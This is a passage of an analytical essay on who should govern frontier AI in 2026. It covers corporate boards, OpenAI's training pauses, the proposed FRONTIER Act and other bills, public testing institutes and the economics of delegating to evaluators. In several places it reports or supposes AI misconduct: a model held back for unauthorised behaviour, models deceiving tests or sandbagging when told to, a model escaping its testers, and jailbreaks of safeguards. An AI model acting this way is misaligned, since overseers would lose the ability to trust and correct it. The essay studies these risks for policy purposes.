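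Three directors chosen by the founders and one acceptable to the staff would make a majority of Anthropic's board. This fits Mowshowitz's conclusion that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company as long as enough of them stay, and the trust to take over after that.

OpenAI's employees decided the outcome in 2023 without having a vote. Anthropic has given its staff a formal vote, which is more orderly, and they may well know more about the models than the trustees do. But they also own shares, and might hesitate to vote for anything that would greatly reduce their value.

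It is also unclear how much the trustees know about AI. The prospectus lists AI safety among the expertise the trust should have. In October its four members were Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity, the national security specialist Richard Fontaine, the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the Harvard astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks the group looks chosen for good governance rather than for AI safety. Capable generalists can still ask good questions if they have independent advice.

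It is less clear that the trustees are independent. A fifth trustee, the former judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Nothing suggests that Cuéllar acted improperly, but a trustee who might later want a job at the company has a reason not to annoy its managers.

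Selling shares to the public also puts a company under pressure from investors. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Broadcom, a supplier that provides computing equipment and has offered to help finance it, also bought about $1 billion of stock. None of these investors can outvote the founders, but a company that needs their money again next year has to consider their views. Altman said in September that OpenAI would put off its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which suggests he takes this pressure seriously.

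The trust hasn't yet faced a public fight like the one at OpenAI. Until it has to choose between the founders and the mission, nobody can be confident about what it would do.

### Restraint and dissent in 2026

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders in April 2026 because of a leap in the model's hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but a less clear practical gain in finding them. So Anthropic was at least partly right about the danger and gave up sales because of it.

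Anthropic still decided alone who would get protection first, although a software flaw could be just as dangerous in a hospital that wasn't on the list. On June 9 it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. The Commerce Department imposed its export controls three days later. Whatever the department's motives, the company's judgement that the safeguards were good enough wasn't final.

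OpenAI's pauses applied to training, which no government controls. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the first pause, in August, to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework. The company stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Liu (2026), in *急踩刹车，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*. New monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the work it covered.

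Liu also reports that outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI had met its own conditions for resuming, and that some suspected a "safety pause" could become an excuse for a disappointing training run. The timing counts somewhat against that suspicion, because it was a bad moment for OpenAI to fall behind on purpose. Its revenue had grown 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion and some investors were unhappy.

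The September pause, which followed the chatbot incident, was broader, covering training, evaluation and any use of tools by the newest models, but it left ChatGPT running. Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". A few days later, OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised concerns. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar": it had become more persistent at its tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

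The internal check worked in this case. Staff objected and the company listened, although this somewhat hurt its own interests. But OpenAI set the standard, measured the model against it and will decide when to resume. OpenAI doesn't seem to think this is enough, either. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to act urgently and treats pacing as a joint job for laboratories and governments.

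On October 9, less than two weeks after holding back the model, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

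The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with the evaluator METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's statements to staff about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right, because the messages that would settle it are confidential. Both accounts could be partly true. A company is entitled to protect some secrets, and an evaluator can't do its work if employees are afraid to talk to it. How the remaining staff interpret the episode matters most for governance, because the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra depended on researchers speaking up, and they will do so less often if they think they could lose their jobs for it.

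### What the White House accord leaves to boards

The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on September 29 relies heavily on such internal checks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

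1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and use.
2. An internal team checks that those controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

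The reports go no further than the company's board, and Görgen points out that no public authority receives them or can impose sanctions. The company hires the auditor, and its directors decide whether a problem is serious, whether the fix is good enough and whether training continues in the meantime. The accord creates no legal requirement, though Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei, who signed it, told reporters it was only "a start".

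Companies hire their own financial auditors too, and that works tolerably well, but the law sets the standards for those audits and a regulator can punish both the company and the auditor. Austin makes a similar point about the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up to coordinate testing and incident reports. They modelled it on the American securities industry's self-regulator, which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the AI version would answer to nobody outside the industry.

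The committees will also vary in independence. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace a director who becomes troublesome. All four layers may depend on the same logs and test results, in which case they will tend to miss the same problems.

### Bostrom's case for widely owned companies

A government could respond to these weaknesses by taking frontier AI away from companies and running it itself, but Bostrom thinks this would probably be worse. He proposes an "open global investment" model, in which one or more companies build AGI, people and governments all over the world can buy shares, and the host government sets safety rules and can halt development. In 2025 he thought the existing system was already fairly close to this, so his proposal is partly an argument for keeping that system.

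In the fullest version, foreign governments, including rivals of the United States, could own shares up to a high limit, such as 20% per country. Different classes of share could carry different numbers of votes. The host government would promise not to nationalise the company or tax it punitively, and the company would put some of its data centres abroad to make seizure harder. Wide ownership is meant to discourage the government from breaking these promises, because powerful people in many countries would lose money if it did. It would also give rival states part of the profits, and so slightly less reason to race.

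The case against nationalisation is largely that it would exclude most of the world from ownership and control. Americans are about 4.2% of the world's population, so a US government project would leave out the other 95.8%. Bostrom measures this inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and close to 1 when one person has everything. If 4.2% of people hold equal shares and everyone else holds nothing, the coefficient is 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates that worldwide share ownership is slightly more equal, with a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92.

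Even the 0.96 figure is based on the assumption that Americans would really control the project. During the Second World War, only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the Manhattan Project, and Harry Truman, the vice-president, learned of it only after President Roosevelt died.

Open investment would exclude fewer people than nationalisation, but it would give a small group far more power. If nationalisation gave all Americans equal shares, any 1% of the world's population could hold at most 24% of the project. The richest 1% own almost half of the world's wealth, and probably a larger fraction of its company shares. Bostrom concedes that people in poor countries would have very little influence under open investment, but replies that they would have even less under the realistic alternatives. Governments and charities could buy shares on their behalf, and taxes on the profits would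 spread some of the money more widely.

Owning shares doesn't necessarily bring control, either. Anthropic's listing moved it closer to Bostrom's model, since far more people can now buy a stake. Buyers of Class A shares get a claim on the profits, but the founders can always outvote them. Bostrom's model allows founders extra votes, although ideally both votes and profits would be spread widely. The argument that open investment is more representative depends on investors having votes, and a company that wants outsiders' money has little reason to offer them many.

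Bostrom also treats the financial interests of political and economic elites as a protection against seizure. The same interests could lead those elites to oppose a safety rule that halved the value of their shares. Competition would also remain, unless the government favoured a single company. Bostrom doesn't choose between one company and several. A single developer could slow down without losing a race, but it would have a monopoly on what might become the world's most powerful technology.

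The model depends on a government that can halt the company's work but can't take the company over. To protect against a takeover, Bostrom suggests, among other things, giving a group of foreign countries keys that could together shut down American data centres if Washington tried to seize the company. Some protections may also make a halt harder. Data centres abroad, for example, would be harder for Washington to seize, but also harder for it to switch off if the company ever had to stop.

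## Should national governments decide?

Bostrom's model requires a government that can halt a company's work. The US government showed that it can in June 2026, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, a forum post from March 2025, had correctly predicted that officials could use existing export laws to threaten AI developers without nationalising them.

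The best argument for letting national governments decide is their power to compel companies. A company can stop only its own work, but a government can order every company in its territory to stop at once, and can fine or prosecute those that refuse. The forum post adds that governments are typically more patient than corporations, although a state that takes control of AI may race harder against other states.

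Governments also answer to people who own no shares in AI companies. In the November midterms, Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Parekh reports that candidates for governor who ran on tougher rules for data centres won in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia. Politicians can't ignore these results as easily as companies can. But elections are an imprecise way to control AI policy, because voters choose one candidate for everything from taxes to wars, and they can't punish decisions they never hear about. The White House's testing framework, for example, is still secret. Foreigners can't vote, even though the June controls were aimed specifically at them.

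### Does the government know enough?

Critics of regulation doubt that officials can tell a safe model from a dangerous one. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, 'Regulate Me, Please!'* (2026) asks why the government would be any better at this than the people who build the models. It quotes Amodei's admissions that smarter models are better at deceiving tests, and that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what goes on inside them. AI regulators also lack the decades of data on crashes and side effects available to regulators of aircraft and medicines, which Amodei often compares with AI.

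This is a good reason to expect an AI regulator to make a lot of mistakes, but not to leave the decision with developers, because Amodei was describing the developers' ignorance. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe, that includes the company that built it, which also makes money from releasing it.

Staffing may be a more practical problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal for mandatory pre-release tests by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. CAISI couldn't block a model, and a developer could release one if CAISI hadn't finished testing it by a deadline. How well the rule worked would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity. If five developers each released a model every two months, CAISI would have 30 to test each year. If a team needed six weeks per model, CAISI would need at least four teams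 to avoid letting some models through untested.

According to Masnick (2026), Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, told the government in June about a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards), and the export controls followed. Amazon may have been right to report it, but a regulator that relies on tips learns only about the problems that somebody chooses to report.

### Slow laws and fast orders

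Congress is slow even when members of both parties agree. On June 4, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft AI bill (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws*, 2026). They introduced its rules for frontier models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. After the attack on Hugging Face, another sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted to add rules on containing models and have a committee take up the bill in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). By mid-September, House committees had approved 11 AI bills, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If the FRONTIER Act doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to start again.

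If the legislation passed, officials would have 180 days to write the main rules, and developers would have at least a year to publish their safety frameworks. The swarm of agents that Amodei warned of in September could arrive before those frameworks are due.

The executive branch could act against Anthropic in a day because it didn't have to persuade anybody first. Neil Chilson and Adam Thierer, who work at free-market think tanks, criticised this "escalation of government intervention" in a post quoted in the R Street Institute's *Anthropic model takedown fuels warning of ‘ad hoc’ AI regulation* (2026). So for frontier AI, the US government can currently act quickly or under rules that everyone knows in advance, but not both. A law could let officials issue a temporary order at once and require them to justify it afterwards.

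### Capture

The companies that would have to follow the rules also know the most about what the rules should contain. Vice-President JD Vance said their requests for regulation felt "like a bit of a Trojan horse". A large company can afford auditors and lawyers that a small competitor can't, so a rule that protects the public can also protect market leaders from competition.

The FRONTIER Act is meant to avoid this by putting its heaviest duties on the biggest companies. A "very large" developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. A "large" one has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A laboratory that spent $20 billion on a model and sold nothing would therefore not have to publish a safety framework or hire an outside evaluator, though the act's emergency powers would still apply to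 it. This exemption looks like a serious gap because some developers may keep their best systems for internal use.

Capture can also happen after a law passes, even at an agency with the expertise it needs. Amodei wants an AI regulator modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which for years let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. The House Transportation Committee concluded in 2020 that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA, and that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts at the company's request. Flying is still extremely safe, so the example hardly shows that regulation is useless. But aviation regulators learn a great deal from each crash, and AI regulators may not get the chance to learn from the worst AI accidents.

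### One strong president

On September 14, President Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the country already had one (JC Post, *What President Trump says is enough to contain rogue AI*, 2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson had said that weekend that Trump, rather than Congress, should take the lead.

There is a respectable case for relying on one person. Alexander Hamilton, defending the proposed US Constitution in the *Federalist* essays, argued that a single executive can act quickly and keep secrets, and that voters know whom to blame for failures. When a committee fails, its members can blame each other. But Hamilton was describing a president whom Congress and the courts could restrain. His co-author James Madison explained why restraints were necessary: "Enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm."

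Suppose a shrewd president would catch 95% of dangerous releases and a careless one 40%, and that the country elects each kind half the time. Relying on the president's judgement would then catch 67.5% on average. A plodding agency that caught 75% under any president would do better, although it would look worse while the shrewd president was in office. People are most tempted to rely on personal judgement when the person in charge seems good at it, and they may be mistaken about how good that person is.

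Somebody also has to be able to notice and object when a president errs. Officials who owe their jobs to the president are badly placed to do it, and outsiders can't compare a decision with a standard they aren't allowed to read. An institution has written standards, has to record its reasons, employs staff who remain when their political bosses leave, and answers to another body that can overrule it. Institutions make plenty of mistakes and can keep a mistaken policy for years, but a developer planning a months-long training run can at least find out what their rules are. By contrast, Trump went from threats to a safety accord with the companies in about two weeks.

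National AI policy can change with each president. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to give the government their safety test results. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and the next president can revoke Trump's orders just as easily. Precedents are harder to undo. Masnick points out that venture capitalists who had warned that Biden would shut down powerful models applauded when Trump did it. The next administration will know that export controls work, and may use them in ways those investors dislike.

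### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon is about who decides what a model may do once the government has bought it. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems.

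Court rulings have been mixed. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

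The government has a good point about authority. Nobody elected Amodei or Altman, and a democracy shouldn't need a supplier's permission for a lawful military operation. A commander would also have reason to worry about a model whose maker could change how it behaves during a war.

Elections are a weaker answer to Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance. A government that can watch its critics closely has an advantage over them, so surveillance weakens the elections that are supposed to hold the government accountable. On weapons, Anthropic has evidence about how often its model makes mistakes, although others could test this too.

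The Pentagon could have ended the disagreement by buying from another company. The designation went further by marking an American company as a danger after the company argued with the government in public. Any agency with power over frontier models would have similar opportunities to punish a company it disliked.

Judges can rule on whether the Pentagon used a legal power properly, but they weren't asked to decide whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon or how much surveillance Americans should accept. Congress could settle both questions in a statute that bound the military and all its suppliers, and it has a better claim to decide them than either side in the lawsuit.

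### The NSA and cryptography

A second conflict began when OpenAI and Anthropic told the government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that protects bank transfers, private messages and state secrets. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), *The New York Times* reported in early December that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency.

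The companies did not announce a pause in their joint statement of December 5. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

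The NSA probably knows more about codes than any other public body, but its motives as a regulator are mixed because it protects American communications and also breaks other people's. In the 1970s it advised IBM on a cipher called DES, whose design resisted a kind of attack that academics didn't publish until around 1990. It also persuaded IBM to accept a shorter key, which made the cipher easier to break by trying every possible key. In 2014 the government's standards institute dropped a random-number generator from its recommendations after leaked documents suggested that the NSA had planted a weakness in it.

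The NSA could have a good reason to request a pause, since publishing a working attack before banks and hospitals can change their software would be reckless. But a pause might also give the NSA time to exploit the flaws itself, and the public can't tell which purpose it has in mind. An agency responsible only for defence would have less reason to keep a flaw secret, so it would be better suited to decide when to publish, with the NSA as an adviser.

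### Four versions of a law

By December there were several proposals to give such decisions a legal basis. In June Amodei had argued for technical testing and auditing similar to the FAA's, with a power to block or reverse releases. As Parekh describes it, the November outline goes further. Developers would assess the risks of each frontier model when they began to train it or use it internally, because an unreleased model can also go wrong or be stolen. A government agency, or testers it licensed, would then examine models for biological, hacking, loss-of-control and national security risks.

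The government could block a release or an internal training run by showing that the model had reached a given level of capability without the safety and security measures required at that level. It wouldn't have to show that disaster was imminent. Parekh calls this something close to a licence to train. Amodei had earlier considered limiting the computing power companies use to improve their models, but now prefers capability thresholds because they reward companies for making their models safer. The embedded evaluators would work much like bank examiners. Anthropic is trying out the speed limit with a 14-day wait.

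Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a much weaker bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) sets out its terms. Trahan's office published a *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, the main rival bill. The table compares these proposals with the EU's AI Act, the only one of the four in force.

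| | Amodei's outline | Leaked Anthropic bill | FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who examines models | An agency, or testers it licenses | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department but need no licence | Evaluators whom Commerce licenses and the largest developers hire | The developer; the Commission can run its own evaluation or appoint experts |
| What the government can stop | Release and internal training | Release or use | Development, release and internal use | Availability on the EU market |
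| When | A model lacks the safeguards required for its capability | An imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from certain causes | An imminent catastrophic risk, with nearly the same thresholds | When the Commission finds it "necessary and appropriate" |
| Who decides | The agency, by a defined process | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it | The Commerce Secretary, with a hearing and court review available | The Commission, with court review |
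| Stricter local rules | States may go further in most areas | Overrides state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting | Overrides similar state laws | Member states mostly can't add their own |

The leaked bill and the FRONTIER Act define disaster in almost the same way, but the FRONTIER Act lets the Commerce Secretary stop a model while its danger is still in dispute. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding, lasts up to 90 days, and can be renewed only with a new finding. The company can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order. Under the leaked bill, the model stays in use until the government has persuaded a judge.

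Requiring a judge's agreement would protect more safe systems but let more dangerous ones through, as a rough estimate based on the reviewers in the earlier table shows. If an agency with their error rate decides alone, it lets through 20% of dangerous systems and wrongly blocks 20% of safe ones. If an equally skilled judge also has to agree before the government can block a system, only 4% of safe systems are wrongly blocked, but 36% of dangerous ones get through. A judge would probably know less about AI than the agency but be better at recognizing a grudge.

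The bill also tilts the court's decision in the developer's favor. According to *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026), the judge would owe no deference to Commerce or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode points out that the bill doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm from not blocking it. Hashim attributes these provisions to Anthropic's experience of a capricious executive branch. After the Pentagon dispute and the June controls, a company would naturally want a judge to check the Commerce Department's power. But protecting companies from bullying by officials in this way would also make it harder for officials to stop a reckless developer.

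TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that Anthropic initially defended the draft as "sensible policies", then promised to rewrite the part about state laws. The company's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, had asked for a power to block dangerous models but warned against "overly broad or heavy-handed regulatory power". The October bill seems to reflect one of these positions and the November outline the other. Until the company publishes new legislative text, it is unclear which it would lobby for.

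The European system has a clear advantage over all three American proposals because it already exists. The Commission can demand documents, obtain access to a model and test it, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to a danger. The Act scheduled the Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models to begin in August 2026. But the system works by controlling access to the European market, so the Commission can do little if a company in California trains a dangerous model and never offers it in Europe.

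### Objections to the proposals

One weakness of both bills is that they allow action only when a danger is imminent. A model that is getting better at deceiving its testers might not meet any definition of imminence until it has escaped, and by then a 45-day order wouldn't be much use. Amodei's outline avoids this problem but gives officials far more discretion. Critics like The Patriot Post object that an agency would have to invent safety standards that nobody yet knows how to write. The agency could start with narrower requirements that it can check, such as whether a company has secured its model weights or monitors its agents during tests. OpenAI employees reportedly complained about missing monitoring, and an inspector could have agreed with them without a theory of how AI models think.

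Another worry is that evaluators may depend on their clients. Under the leaked bill, a company could pay its own evaluator as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects that unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) has stronger safeguards on paper. The government would have to determine that an evaluator was independent of the AI industry before licensing it, and would revoke the licence if the evaluator's methods became obsolete or if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected. The developer would still choose and pay the evaluator, so some of the pressure to be lenient would remain.

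The FRONTIER Act lets officials raise its threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations, but not lower it. As methods improve, developers will need less computing power to reach the same ability, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below the threshold.

The act also defines protection as acceptable if it makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. In the earlier example of a medical system that would save 5,000 lives, a 1 in 250 chance of killing a million people means 4,000 expected deaths, so the system would pass on a literal reading. Many people would want a much larger margin, but the act leaves that judgment to evaluators chosen for their technical skill. Congress could fix this by writing the required margin into the law.

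Supporters of regulation disagree about state law. A national standard would spare companies from having to follow fifty sets of rules. But Hashim objects that the leaked bill would override state laws without ever letting Commerce set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so only another act of Congress could strengthen it. The FRONTIER Act at least lets officials update their rules. Amodei now wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. This makes sense while Congress is so slow, because a state can then correct a federal rule that proves too weak. However, a badly informed state legislature could also block something useful.

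Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the outline has had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. On the same day, OpenAI's leaders published an essay calling for shared limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but Parekh notes that the essay gives the government no role in enforcing them.

The new Congress will be keener on regulation than the old one, but Trump can veto what it passes, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, hopes that the threat of a veto will produce a light-touch compromise. Such a compromise seems unlikely to include a power to stop training when no danger is imminent. Temporary emergency orders have a better chance, since three House Republicans have already sponsored a bill that includes them.

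## How much should be left to independent experts?

A government with emergency powers over AI models still has to know when to use them. It could ask independent experts for advice and then decide for itself, or let the experts decide. Economists have studied this choice in models where the expert knows more than the authority but wants a slightly different result.

### Advice or delegation?

Suppose the right policy for a new system lies somewhere between 0, a complete ban, and 1, release without restrictions. An expert knows exactly where it lies, but the authority knows only that every point is equally likely. The loss from a mistake is the square of its size, so a policy that is 0.2 too permissive causes a loss of 0.04. The expert wants a policy more permissive than the right one by an amount b, the expert's bias.

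An authority that decides alone does best by choosing 0.5, and its average loss is 1/12, or about 0.083. If it lets the expert decide, the policy is always too permissive by b, and the loss is b². Delegation is therefore better than an uninformed choice when b is below about 0.29. That is more than a quarter of the scale, so even a fairly biased expert can be better than an ignorant authority.

An authority that asks a biased expert for advice can't simply correct for the bias, because an expert who expects the correction will exaggerate. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that the expert can credibly report only a range that contains the right answer. If the expert wants a policy 0.1 higher than the right one (b = 0.1), the expert can credibly say only whether the right policy is below or above 0.3. The authority then picks the middle of the range, 0.15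 or 0.65. When the right policy is exactly 0.3, the expert would like 0.4, which is equally far from both, and so gains nothing by lying. The average squared error is 0.031, three times what it would be if the expert decided. Once b reaches 0.25, the expert can't credibly report anything.

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, compared the two approaches and found that an authority should delegate unless the conflict of interest is too large relative to its uncertainty. The authority can also let the expert decide up to a fixed limit. In this example the best limit is 1 − b, which stops the expert from choosing the most permissive policies. The table shows the average loss under each approach, so lower is better.

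| Expert's bias | Authority decides alone | Authority asks for advice | Expert decides freely | Expert decides up to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 0.2 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 0.3 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.054 |
| 0.4 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

When an expert's bias is 0.3, giving the expert full discretion leads to worse decisions than deciding without expert knowledge. Delegating with limits is still better than deciding without the expert until the bias reaches 0.5.

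Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the authority worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. An expert who fears a veto has a reason to propose whatever will get past it. But Dessein's result assumes that losses rise smoothly with the size of the mistake. Where one wrong release could do irreversible harm, a veto may be justified even if it makes experts less candid. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, found that experts may tell a decision-maker less when the decision-maker has some information of their own. But a ministry with its own testers would also need the advice less, so this is hardly a reason for governments not to build up their own knowledge.

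Experts also make mistakes, and forecasters' record on AI suggests large ones. If an expert's estimates are typically off by 0.2 in either direction, the expected loss from delegating rises by 0.04, and delegating beats an uninformed choice only when the expert's bias is below 0.21. The authority usually doesn't know the bias either. Suppose, ignoring these errors, that the bias is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.4. The expected loss from delegating is then 0.085, slightly worse than deciding alone, even though a known bias of 0.25, the average of the two, would be acceptable.

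### When the company pays the evaluator

An evaluator whose fee comes from the company it tests has a bias of this kind, mainly because it hopes for another contract.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned the auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and their factories polluted less. The scheme worked by changing whom the auditors needed to please, without teaching them anything new about pollution.

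An evaluator paid by the company it reviews may still be independent enough if its pay doesn't depend on its verdict. Drug companies' fees cover much of the cost of drug reviews at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but a company owes the fee whether or not the agency approves its drug, and it can't choose another regulator. Most AI evaluators lack these protections. Even an evaluator that refuses all payment needs the developer's permission to examine its models, which the developer can withhold as easily as a fee.

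### Public testers and scientific panels

Governments have mostly kept AI experts in an advisory role. None of the main public bodies can order a developer to do anything.

| Body | What it can see | Who pays | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers agree to share, some before release | The British government | Test, publish and advise ministers |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Models that developers agree to share, some before release | The US government | Test and advise the rest of the government |
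| EU scientific panel | Published work, and documents the Commission may demand at its request | The European Commission | Send the Commission a formal alert |
| UN scientific panel | Mostly published work | The United Nations | Publish an annual report |
| International AI Safety Report | Mostly published work | Chiefly the British government | Publish a summary of the evidence |

The UK AI Security Institute probably knows the most. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on two years of research on more than 30 frontier systems, in fields from chemistry to the ability of models to copy themselves. Testers found vulnerabilities in the safeguards of every system they tried, but the expert effort needed to get round them for certain malicious requests differed fortyfold between two models released six months apart. A minister could use that finding, and a review of published papers would not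 have produced it. The institute also found that models could sometimes underperform on purpose when told to, which is a concern for anyone who relies on test scores, although by late 2025 there was no evidence of models doing so spontaneously.

The institute says its budget is about £66 million a year. OpenAI took in roughly that much revenue every day or so in the second quarter of 2026. The institute's American counterpart, CAISI, started with far less, up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, when it was called the AI Safety Institute. CAISI's reach grew in May 2026, when the Commerce Department signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes the agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put speed first.

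Public funding makes these institutes independent of the AI companies they evaluate, but not of politicians. In 2025 both governments dropped the word "safety" from their institute's name. A new name doesn't necessarily change the tests an institute runs, but politicians who can rename it can also change what it works on.

The EU's panel of up to 60 independent experts has fewer testers, but its alerts go to a body that can restrict a model. The UN panel has 40 members from around the world. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which draws on more than 100 experts. The British institute provides its secretariat. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report give countries without a testing institute a common account of the evidence. Neither can make up for evidence that developers never publish, and because they rely on largely the same papers,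 agreement between them is weaker confirmation than it appears.

### Evaluators inside the companies

For most of this decade, outsiders tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The danger from a model used internally also depends on the company's monitoring, which nobody can inspect by questioning the model.

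This is the argument for the "employee-like access" that Amodei promised in September and Altman promised to match. Embedded evaluators would check whether a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects Amodei's comparison with bank examiners because a bank can't remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. No rule about fees would remove this kind of bias. However, METR's record is evidence that it isn't lenient toward its friends. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report about automated research and found that the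 report did not adequately support its conclusion.

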